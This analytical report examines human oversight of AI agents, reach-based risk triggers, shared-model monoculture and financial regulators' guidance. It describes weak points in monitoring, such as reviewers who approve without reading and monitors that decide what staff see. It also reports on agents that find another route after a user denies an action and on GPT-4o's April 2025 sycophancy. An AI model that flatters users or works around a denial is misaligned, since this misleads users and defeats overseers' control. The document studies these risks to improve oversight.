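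**Time and steps between checks.** Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds, but the longest runs, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were also giving the agent more freedom.

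People supervised most business systems more closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files, unless the user turns this off. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This high rate doesn't prove that users are careless or that they trust the tool. Most of the requests may be fine, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

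Many users stop looking at individual requests. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still supervising in a different way. That seems right for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but interrupting an agent after it has sent an email achieves little.

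A better measure is how long people spend on each request and whether they open the document it concerns. A company has to keep records to know this. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists ten signals that a firm needs to reconstruct an AI trading agent's decision. Of these, human approvals and overrides were the eighth most often recorded in the studies it reviewed.

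**Irreversible actions.** Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its customers' agent actions were irreversible and that 73% had a person involved in some way. These estimates are rough because Claude classified each action on its own, without seeing the customer's whole system. Even a small share can matter, since at a rate of 0.8% an agent taking 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

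To assess how far a failure can spread, a company can list the accounts, records and systems that an agent's permissions let it reach. The list should cover permissions the agent has never used, because an attacker who takes over the agent could use them.

AI companies' internal agents are an extreme case of limited human oversight. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses Anthropic's figures to show how little of its internal agents' work people see. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. Staff read about 50, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Those 50 may be the ones that most need review, but that depends almost entirely on the monitors.

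### How errors add up between checks

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proposes ranking a bank's AI agents by autonomy, reversibility and "blast radius", meaning how much an agent's actions can reach. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity.

They borrow their reasoning from lending, where a bank multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan it would lose and the amount outstanding. For an agent, they multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius. Severity falls if people are likely to notice the harm in time and able to repair it. Autonomy matters because an agent that takes more steps before anyone looks has more chances to go wrong:

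chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Here h is the chance of an error at each step, and T is the number of steps between checks. If h is 1%, the chance of getting ten steps in a row right is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one error is 9.6%. Over 100 steps it is 63.4%. (Nagaraj and Lee describe this chance as rising faster than the number of steps, but it rises more slowly: ten times as many steps make an error less than seven times as likely.)

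The formula assumes independence, meaning each step has the same 1% chance of error whatever happened before. Real agents' errors are often not independent. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy and the agent makes no errors on them, but it gets 10% of steps wrong on the tenth. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but only about 10% of 100-step tasks would contain an error, instead of 63%, and those tasks would contain about ten errors each.

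Errors can also compound. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes agents that store and reuse a wrong result, or make one mistake that causes several more. Compounding doesn't change the chance that a run contains at least one error, but it makes the runs that go wrong much worse. A company should therefore treat the 63% figure as a reason to test long runs, not as a forecast.

Having a person review every step helps only to the extent that they catch errors. If they catch half of all errors, again independently, the chance that at least one gets through in 100 steps falls from 63% to 39%. If they catch 90%, it falls to 9.5%, about the same as for ten steps with no reviewer. If they approve everything without reading it, the chance stays at 63%.

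### One model, two agents

A bank builds two agents on Osprey, the invented assistant. One drafts internal memos, and the other sends payments that the bank can rarely recover. Suppose each agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its tasks, and staff notice 80% of those mistakes.

| | Memo drafter | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| When staff see the output | Before anyone relies on it | After the money has gone |
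| Cost of an uncorrected mistake | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Mistakes that staff can repair once they notice | All | 5% |
| Share of the harm that remains | 20% | 96% |
| Expected harm per task | $4 | $192 |
| How far one fault spreads | One memo | A batch of 500 payments |

The payment agent is 48 times as dangerous per task, although the model and the error rate are the same. If one fault affects a whole batch, the expected harm is $96,000 per batch. A capability test would show no difference, as when Osprey gained the power to send emails.

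The bank could have the same staff check each payment before it is sent. If they still caught 80% of mistakes, the expected harm would fall from $192 to $40 per payment, so the timing of the check matters far more here than simply having one.

Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that only prevention, such as removing the agent's power to take the action, works against irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that a reviewer can't intercept the action. The argument is therefore weaker when a clerk approves payments in advance, and can intercept some of them, than when the clerk reads a report the next morning.

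They also warn against scoring the three factors separately, because an attacker who hijacks an agent simultaneously makes a harmful action more likely, hides it from staff and widens what the agent can reach. In their simulation, which uses invented numbers, the expected loss was about twice what a bank would calculate by multiplying the three factors' averages.

### How well do people check?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only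 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Training does not seem to eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to critically evaluate a model's output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors who received sound advice averaged 84.9%, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%.

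Some results are less alarming. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI advice and abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38, or about 7%. In another 29, the advice corrected their mistake. The 7% is a share of all the assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't comparable with the radiologists' results. The experts had made their own estimate before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them. An organisation could easily ask its reviewers to do the same.

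People supervising an agent often have to judge a request in isolation, without the subject knowledge that doctors have when checking a diagnosis. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these seven. The figure is 32% without a harmless call to the airport, which nearly everyone allowed. Of the 34 people in this group, 12 let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet.

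Another group set standing rules in advance, such as never letting the agent spend money. These rules could have settled most of the day's decisions, but the group set 114 of the 140 to have the agent ask each time. When the agent asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. People in every group reported a strong sense of control, so a company can't rely on reviewers' own reports to judge whether they are effective.

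Better information helps reviewers. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to object.

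| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the fall from 55% is large. Even with the best display, people let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the simple one. At 33 seconds each, the clerk's 400 payments would take about 3 hours and 40 minutes to check, and 1,000 payments more than nine hours. A company can calculate this time before promising that a person will check every action.

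People are also less likely to object when objecting takes more effort. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took more work. Similarly, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

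Warnings about particular answers may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, which was wrong in three. Those who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each answer scored 7.6 percentage points higher. But three other AI models determined the light's color, so it could show green if they all made the same mistake.

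### Can a company switch the trigger off by adding a reviewer?

An organization can avoid a trigger based on human oversight without reducing risk. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates an agent's autonomy from 1, where a person must approve every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. A bank could move its payment agent from 5 to 1 by adding an "approve" button and a clerk to press it. If the clerk approves everything without reading it, the risk stays the same despite the lower rating. The risk may even rise, because other staff may become less careful once they believe someone is checking.

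The objection is sound against any rating that counts reviewers. It isn't a reason to ignore reviewers, though, because good ones prevent harm, and a company that got no credit for them would have less reason to pay for them. It would be better to give companies credit only for reviewer performance they have measured. Gan and Gan propose detection tests, which measure how many errors of a specified kind people find with and without their usual automated checker.

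US nuclear regulators already require reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and to pass an operating test every year.

Repeating the test matters because skills fade. In an observational study that Gan and Gan cite, doctors doing colonoscopies without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. Changes in the patients or the doctors' effort might explain some of the fall. Gan and Gan also built a model in which a better automated checker leaves an organisation more exposed when the checker fails. With the best checker, the organisation finds 99.3% of errors in normal times, but it stops practising and finds only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a poorer checker, it finds 86.8% in normal times and 75% during a failure.

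The bank could test its clerk by adding 40 wrong payments to the queue over a month, while making sure none can be sent. If the clerk stops 22, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 70%, and the agent should keep its rating of 5. The bank must also count how many good payments the clerk rejects, because a clerk who rejects everything will catch every planted error. It should also check that the agent can't get around a rejection. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the problem of an agent that finds another way to the same result when a user denies one action.

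Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and a clerk who suspects a test will look harder. An attacker will also try tricks that the bank hasn't thought of. The results therefore probably overstate how well the reviewer performs in practice, so a poor score is stronger evidence than a good one.

Until the bank has run such a test, it should rate the agent as if the clerk were not there. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly gives a separate status, "unprofiled", to agents whose reliability nobody has established. The institution must then establish the agent's reliability, suspend its work or document that it accepts a high risk.

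Suppose the bank now shows the clerk each invoice, halves the queue and lets the clerk reject payments without asking a supervisor. In the next test, the clerk stops 37 of 40. That would justify a lower rating, but only under the tested conditions. The trigger should fire again if the queue grows back to 400, the clerk's median decision time drops to five seconds, or the agent gains the power to change payees' bank details.

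## How much should reach count?

A model's reach can mean the number of people who use it, the number of decisions it influences, or the number of organisations that depend on it. These numbers can differ widely. The invented property firm had one Osprey account but ranked 400,000 rental applications in a year. A tool for reading referral letters might have only 3,000 users, but its failure could leave 40 hospitals unable to book appointments.

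*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study written for the European Commission, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It excludes people who only encounter the model's output, because otherwise nearly every internet user would count. This exclusion makes sense for machine-written adverts and spam filters, but it also leaves out the 400,000 rental applicants. A developer that counts decisions as well as users would include them.

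### One fault in 100,000 conversations

Suppose Osprey gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. At 10,000 conversations a day, this happens about once every ten days. At 100 million a day, it happens 1,000 times a day, although the model is no worse.

Tests before release can easily miss a fault this rare. A test of 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of producing it once, and testers would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance. The developer could run a large test and find nothing, and users could then receive the dangerous advice 1,000 times on the first day.

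The fault rate a developer can accept therefore depends on reach. If the developer will tolerate one dangerous answer a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 is low enough for the smaller service, but the larger one needs 1 in 100 million. Testers would need about 300 million conversations to have a good chance of seeing a fault that rare, so a developer with very wide reach also has to look for faults after release.

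### When many organisations share a fault

Two models can cause the same total number of failures but very different amounts of harm if one model's failures happen all at once. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve asks banks to consider this in their own models, but the same problem arises between organisations.

Suppose 200 town councils use software to process housing benefit, and each council's system has a 1% chance of failing in any week. Neighbouring councils can lend enough staff to help five councils at a time. Whether the councils use separate systems or share one, they can expect 104 week-long failures a year in total, counting one for each council affected. If the systems are separate and fail independently, about one of those failures a year leaves a council without help. If the councils share a system, all 200 fail together about once every two years and 195 get no help, which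 averages about 100 failures without help a year.

Sharing a model can also do harm when nothing malfunctions. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) considers two firms that can each rank job candidates in their own way or use the same, more accurate algorithm. Each firm may have good reason to choose the algorithm, yet together they can end up with worse hires. If the algorithm underrates an excellent candidate, both firms miss that person, whereas a second firm using its own method might have spotted them.

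*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real decisions. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used screening software from one supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the supplier's models used the results to decide which applicants to recommend. The models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and these were usually rejected without human review.

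If each application had independently carried that 41.8% chance of rejection, only about one in 6,000 people who applied for ten positions would have failed at all ten. The actual figure was 4%, or one in 25. Sharing a supplier may not explain the whole gap, because weak applicants and people who apply for very competitive jobs would often fail with separate screeners too. But Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model and found that each applicant would have been recommended by at least one model. Some people apparently failed everywhere they applied even though they suited other jobs.

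A good overall result is weak reassurance about a widely used system. In the same data, the software recommended Black applicants about 90% as often as white applicants across all positions combined, well above American regulators' 80% warning level. But about 11% of individual positions fell below that level for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. A supplier with many customers should check its results for each of them.

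These were narrow hiring models, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that companies can also exclude the same people when they build different tools on one general-purpose model.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that sharing an algorithm shuts more people out. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whichever algorithms the employers use. A shared bias may also be easier to find and fix, because inspectors have only one algorithm to examine. They accept that employers lose information by relying on one algorithm, but a single system that combined several could recover it, if such a system worked in practice.

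Their first argument depends on there being a fixed number of places, which is roughly true of jobs and flats. It doesn't work for insurance claims or benefit payments, because when a shared model wrongly denies a claim, no other claimant gets the money.

Buying from different suppliers may not help much either. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies had more closely correlated failures than two weaker models from the same company. Real markets could dampen or amplify this effect. It is also hard to say how much agreement between models is too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) explains that the answer depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. For example, two models that each answer 95% of easy questions correctly must agree on at least 90% of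 them, which is no cause for concern.

A developer deciding whether to review a model more deeply can ask how many organisations would have to stop important work if the model failed, and how many of them have another way to do it. This is more practical than counting accounts, which wouldn't give the developer either number.

### Ten thousand businesses

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model can qualify through its capabilities, which the law presumes from the computing power used to train it, or through a decision by the European Commission.

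For that decision, Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria. Five concern the model itself, such as its size, training data, test results and access to tools. The other two concern reach:

- whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the law presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end-users, for which the law gives no figure.

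The presumption for models with 10,000 business users settles only one criterion. The Commission still has to weigh all the criteria together, so such a model does not automatically fall under the extra duties.

The figure of 10,000 is easy to check but measures dependence badly. A one-person consultancy counts as much as a national bank, and a software company that builds Osprey into a product for 5,000 clinics could count as one business user. Röttger and colleagues point out a similar problem with counting customers who connect their own software to a model, since each may serve many more people. They suggest that every large provider of model access, including companies that offer other developers' models, should report its number of users each month so that the regulator can add them up. They expect a reasonable trigger to be in the millions of users.

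They also argue that a widely used model doesn't need to be especially capable to cause harm. A chatbot with a slight political slant might barely affect one person but could shift public debate if millions used it. They think such harms are almost certainly happening already, although they doubt that reach alone could cause a catastrophe. The draft code of practice they examined concentrated on dangerous capabilities and treated bias as secondary, so a model that qualified because of its reach could get a review focused mostly on problems unrelated to its reach.

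### Forty-five million people

The EU's Digital Services Act has a clearer threshold. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has to publish the average monthly number of EU users for ChatGPT's search feature.

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
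|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | about 120 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from Gülen's *ChatGPT search hits 41 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025), the third from Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, and the last from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

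The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to children, elections and users' mental well-being. That is about 15 months after OpenAI reported passing the threshold, and by then the service had more than four times the threshold number of users. Part of the delay came from deciding what kind of service ChatGPT was, which the Commission should be able to do faster for the next chatbot.

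It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because searching the web is one way it can answer queries. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think ordinary chat could still be covered as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

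A chatbot's regulatory position also depends on where its owner offers it. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The risk to a user who asks either chatbot for advice about depression is much the same.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

If ordinary chat is excluded, the extra duties would not cover the part of ChatGPT where one of its best-documented faults occurred. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

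A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what had changed. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to score higher. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to improve the use of memory and provide fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score that had kept sycophancy in check.

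The update did well in most checks before launch. Its results on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

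Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good results, and it launched the model. It later said this was "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had just trained the model to improve those ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial. A larger trial with the same measure would have made OpenAI more confident without fixing this problem.

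The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early signs over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions given to the model with each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Many users therefore had the faulty model for around three days before the first fix. Nobody has published a count of how many people it led into a serious mistake, but one in 100,000 weekly users would have been 5,000 people.

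OpenAI then changed its launch review:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only testers' judgement and the user trial looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the process.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- Expert testers' impressions carry more weight.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

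These are OpenAI's own accounts, and they don't show how well the new process works. The first change is the most important, because it gives testers' doubts a formal role in the decision. OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. A trigger based on the size of the change might not have fired, but one based on reach would have, since the company knew how many people used ChatGPT.

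### Forecasts, small deployments and benefits

Critics of reach triggers point out that a developer learns a model's reach only after releasing it. This is a problem for a new product, because a forecast of its reach could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It is much less of a problem when a new model or update goes into an existing product. The developer should then count the product's current users, because the new version has none of its own until it replaces the old one.

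Reach should be able to raise a model's rating but never lower it, because a model with few users can also do grave harm. One that sets drug doses for 20 patients could kill several of them, and a criminal needs only one account to get help with an attack. A rating that multiplied the severity of harm by the number of users would give both cases low priority.

Wide use also spreads benefits. If Osprey helps far more people than it harms, having more users is better, and a month's delay does more harm when more people are waiting. But the benefit of finding a fault also grows with reach, while the cost of the reviewers' time hardly rises. For an update, delay usually does only modest harm because people can keep using the previous version.

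The argument that wide use exposes faults is partly right. Suppose the dangerous medical advice again occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, 1 of every 100 people who receive it reports it, and the developer needs four days after the first report to fix it.

| Conversations a day | Average wait for the first report | Dangerous answers before the first report | Further dangerous answers during the four-day fix |
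|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 days | About 100 | 0.4 |
| 1 million | 10 days | About 100 | 40 |
| 100 million | 2.4 hours | About 100 | 4,000 |

Someone reports the fault much sooner on the larger service, but about as many people get dangerous advice before then. After the report, the larger service does far more damage because its developer can't fix the model instantly. A developer with wide reach therefore gains a lot from restoring an old version quickly. If the fix in the last row had taken four hours, only about 170 more people would have received the advice.

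### A review at each user threshold

Under staged access, the developer gives the model to a limited number of people, reviews what happened, and then raises the limit. The developer doesn't need an accurate forecast of reach, because it controls how many people can use the model at each stage.

If Osprey's first 10,000 users each have one conversation a day, they will have had 300,000 conversations after 30 days. By then, there is a 95% chance that the dangerous advice has occurred at least once, and the expected number of dangerous answers is three. With 100,000 users, the developer could learn as much in three days. Each tenfold increase in users lets reviewers look for faults that are ten times rarer, so it makes sense to hold reviews at 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million users.

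This works only if someone notices the fault. If the developer waits for complaints, and one in 100 people who get a dangerous answer complains, it would take 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of receiving a complaint. By then, the model would have given about 300 dangerous answers. The developer should instead search conversations for signs of harm, within the limits of users' privacy, and have experts read a sample.

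Popular products can stage their updates quickly. With ten million users, Osprey's developer could send an update to 1% of them and have 300,000 conversations to examine three days later, which fits a schedule of one update every three weeks. Companies that depend on Osprey could receive the update last, so that one bad update would not stop them all at once.

User thresholds alone would still have missed the property firm. The developer would need separate thresholds for the number of decisions and the number of dependent organisations, and would have to require customers to report both numbers. A customer could lie, but the developer could at least compare the reported number of decisions with the number of requests the account sends.

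Staging has other limits. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group first, but the trial measured the wrong thing. A three-day stage is too short to show whether people become dependent on a chatbot over several months, so the developer would have to follow some early users for longer. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control how many people use it. A model that can help someone build a weapon can help one of the first 10,000 users do it, so the developer has to test for that ability before the first stage begins.

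## Why do general capabilities weaken triggers tied to one use?

A loan-scoring model estimates whether a borrower will repay and can't do much else, so a reviewer who knows its purpose can work out what to test and who might suffer from its mistakes. Osprey, the invented assistant, can draft an email, judge a benefit claim or make a payment, depending on what someone asks for and which systems it can reach. Approving it for one of these jobs doesn't prevent people from using it for the others.

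### What a use-based trigger takes for granted

A trigger tied to use works only if reviewers know the model's purpose when they examine it, the model has few uses, tests for its purpose predict how it will perform, and the organisation controls what people do with it afterwards.

The Federal Reserve assumes throughout its guidance on bank models that a model's purpose is known. It says effective development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, which then guides the choice of data, methods and tests. Developers of general-purpose models often train a model first and then learn from customers what it is good for. They could state the purpose as "general assistance", but no test could show that a model had failed to meet it.

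Even within one company, a model's range of uses can be a problem. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn that staff can use an off-the-shelf model for more than one purpose and so go beyond the uses that reviewers approved. All of them work at the American bank Wells Fargo but write in a personal capacity. They say banks use such models, for example, to summarise customers' phone complaints, summarise research for credit decisions and draft legal documents. They also tie a model's inherent risk directly to its use, so a bank that used one model for all three tasks would need three risk ratings for it.

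A general model is harder to test than a loan scorer because people can phrase requests however they like. A loan scorer takes the same details from every applicant, and testers can check it on past applications. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that free-form requests differ so much that a generative model's performance can vary widely on a single task. One employee might ask Osprey to summarise a complaint, while another might ask for "two lines for my boss" about the same complaint and get a summary that omits the customer's allegation of fraud.

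Control over how a model is used is the assumption that fails most completely. A bank can connect a loan scorer to only one screen in its lending system, but anyone with access to Osprey can give it a new use by typing a sentence, without an engineer, new software or permission. Narrow models can also be put to new uses, as when a bank started using a forecast of branch visits to close branches, but a whole team had to decide to make that change.

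A company can restore most of these assumptions by building a narrow product. If it puts Osprey in a tool that accepts only a photo of an electricity meter and returns only the reading, a use-based review works almost as well as it does for a loan scorer. The review works less well when staff can enter any text they like.

### One assistant, three jobs

A hypothetical city welfare office buys Osprey in January to help its 300 caseworkers draft emails. The office's reviewers check 500 drafts and find that 490 need no correction. They rate Osprey low-risk because a caseworker will read every email before sending it.

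In April, a caseworker with a long backlog pastes in an applicant's bank statements and asks for an email "telling her whether she qualifies". Osprey writes a polite refusal, which the caseworker reads and sends. As far as the office knows, Osprey is still drafting emails, but it has just decided a benefit claim. None of the 500 test drafts required Osprey to apply the eligibility rules, so its 98% success rate is no evidence that the refusal was right.

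In September, the finance team connects Osprey to the payment system so that it can pay suppliers' invoices without asking anyone.

| Who could have seen it coming? | Emails | Benefit decisions | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey's developer | Yes, it advertised this use | Only as something a customer might do | Only in general, because it built Osprey to use tools |
| The office's reviewers | Yes, they approved it | Yes, if they had asked what else caseworkers would want | Yes, if the finance team needed their approval |
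| The caseworkers' managers | Yes | Only by reading the requests | Only if the finance team told them |

The payments are the easiest new use to catch in advance, because somebody has to give Osprey access to the payment system. The office can make that step a trigger, but a trigger of this kind would miss the benefit decisions because they needed no new access.

A reviewer could still have foreseen these uses, because caseworkers spend much of their time deciding claims and would probably want help with that. Reviewers of a general-purpose model should ask what other work its users do, and test the model on the riskiest of those tasks even if nobody has requested it.

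### American supervisors leave generative AI out

SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance, excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote that calls these models "novel and rapidly evolving." The footnote also says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any system the guidance doesn't cover, so banks have to work out for themselves how to govern generative AI.

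Even without the footnote, generative AI would have fit the Federal Reserve's definition of a model poorly. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, but generative AI can produce other kinds of output, such as emails.

The exclusion depends on the technology rather than the use, which can produce odd results. Suppose a bank approves small loans with a complex statistical model, which the guidance covers. If the bank instead uses Osprey to read the applications and decide, the guidance no longer applies, even though the applicants and loans are the same and Osprey is much harder to test.

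There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, accepts that the old guidance suited statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful adoption. It objects that regulators removed one framework without supplying another, and predicts that examiners will ask banks how they test and monitor generative AI anyway. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun to ask about AI in general during routine examinations.

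The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve, said in April that the agencies would publish a request for information "in the near future". The request would cover model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's briefing, still described the request as planned. The OCC (2026) had listed no such request among its bulletins by 2 December, so it apparently had not been published.

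On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners to use in reviewing banks' use of AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC suggests that banks classify a system by the consequences of failure, the authority they have given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

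The OCC doesn't supervise welfare offices, but its test would distinguish Osprey's email drafting from its payments, even though the same model is used for both. The test would also classify the benefit decisions as serious, but only if someone knew about them.

The framework replaces a single statement of purpose with a list of limits. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record what a system is and isn't designed to do, who may use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must step in. It may do this before deployment and again after any material change. Limits on actions are useful because software can enforce them, for example by blocking every payment above $500. They would not have stopped the April refusal, because Osprey was allowed to write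 emails.

Morrison Foerster also stresses that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. A bank could leave all this unwritten without breaking any rule in the framework, though its examiner might question the omission.

### Canada keeps AI in scope

OSFI, the Canadian supervisor, broadened the scope of its Guideline E-23. The old version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, according to DWW's commentary on the change. The new one covers any model that "processes input data to generate results", and OSFI names AI and machine learning in the definition. DWW expects it to cover banks' administrative and human resources models as well as their financial ones.

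A Canadian bank that replaced its statistical loan model with Osprey would therefore still have to rate and review the system. But OSFI also relies on the model's owner to set out a well-defined purpose, including the model's scope and how people will use its outputs. Applying OSFI's expectations to Osprey doesn't make its purpose any easier to define.

The Canadian approach does assign someone to look for new uses. OSFI expects institutions to survey their staff and departments periodically for new models and to update the status of existing ones. If the welfare office asked its teams only which models they used, they would answer "Osprey" in both January and April, and the survey could miss a new use. The office would learn more by asking each team for the last five tasks it gave Osprey.

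### Can the deployer review every use?

The OCC and OSFI leave the review of each use to the organisation that uses the model. This makes sense because the welfare office knows its claimants, its rules and the harm a wrong refusal does far better than Osprey's developer does.

Checking the new kinds of task that caseworkers try might take less than half of one person's year. Suppose each of the 300 caseworkers tries one a month, or 3,600 a year in total. Caseworkers do similar jobs, so perhaps nine in ten of these tasks would repeat one that the office had already checked. At two hours for a short check, the remaining 360 would take 720 hours. Reviewing all 3,600 would take 7,200 hours, the work of more than four people.

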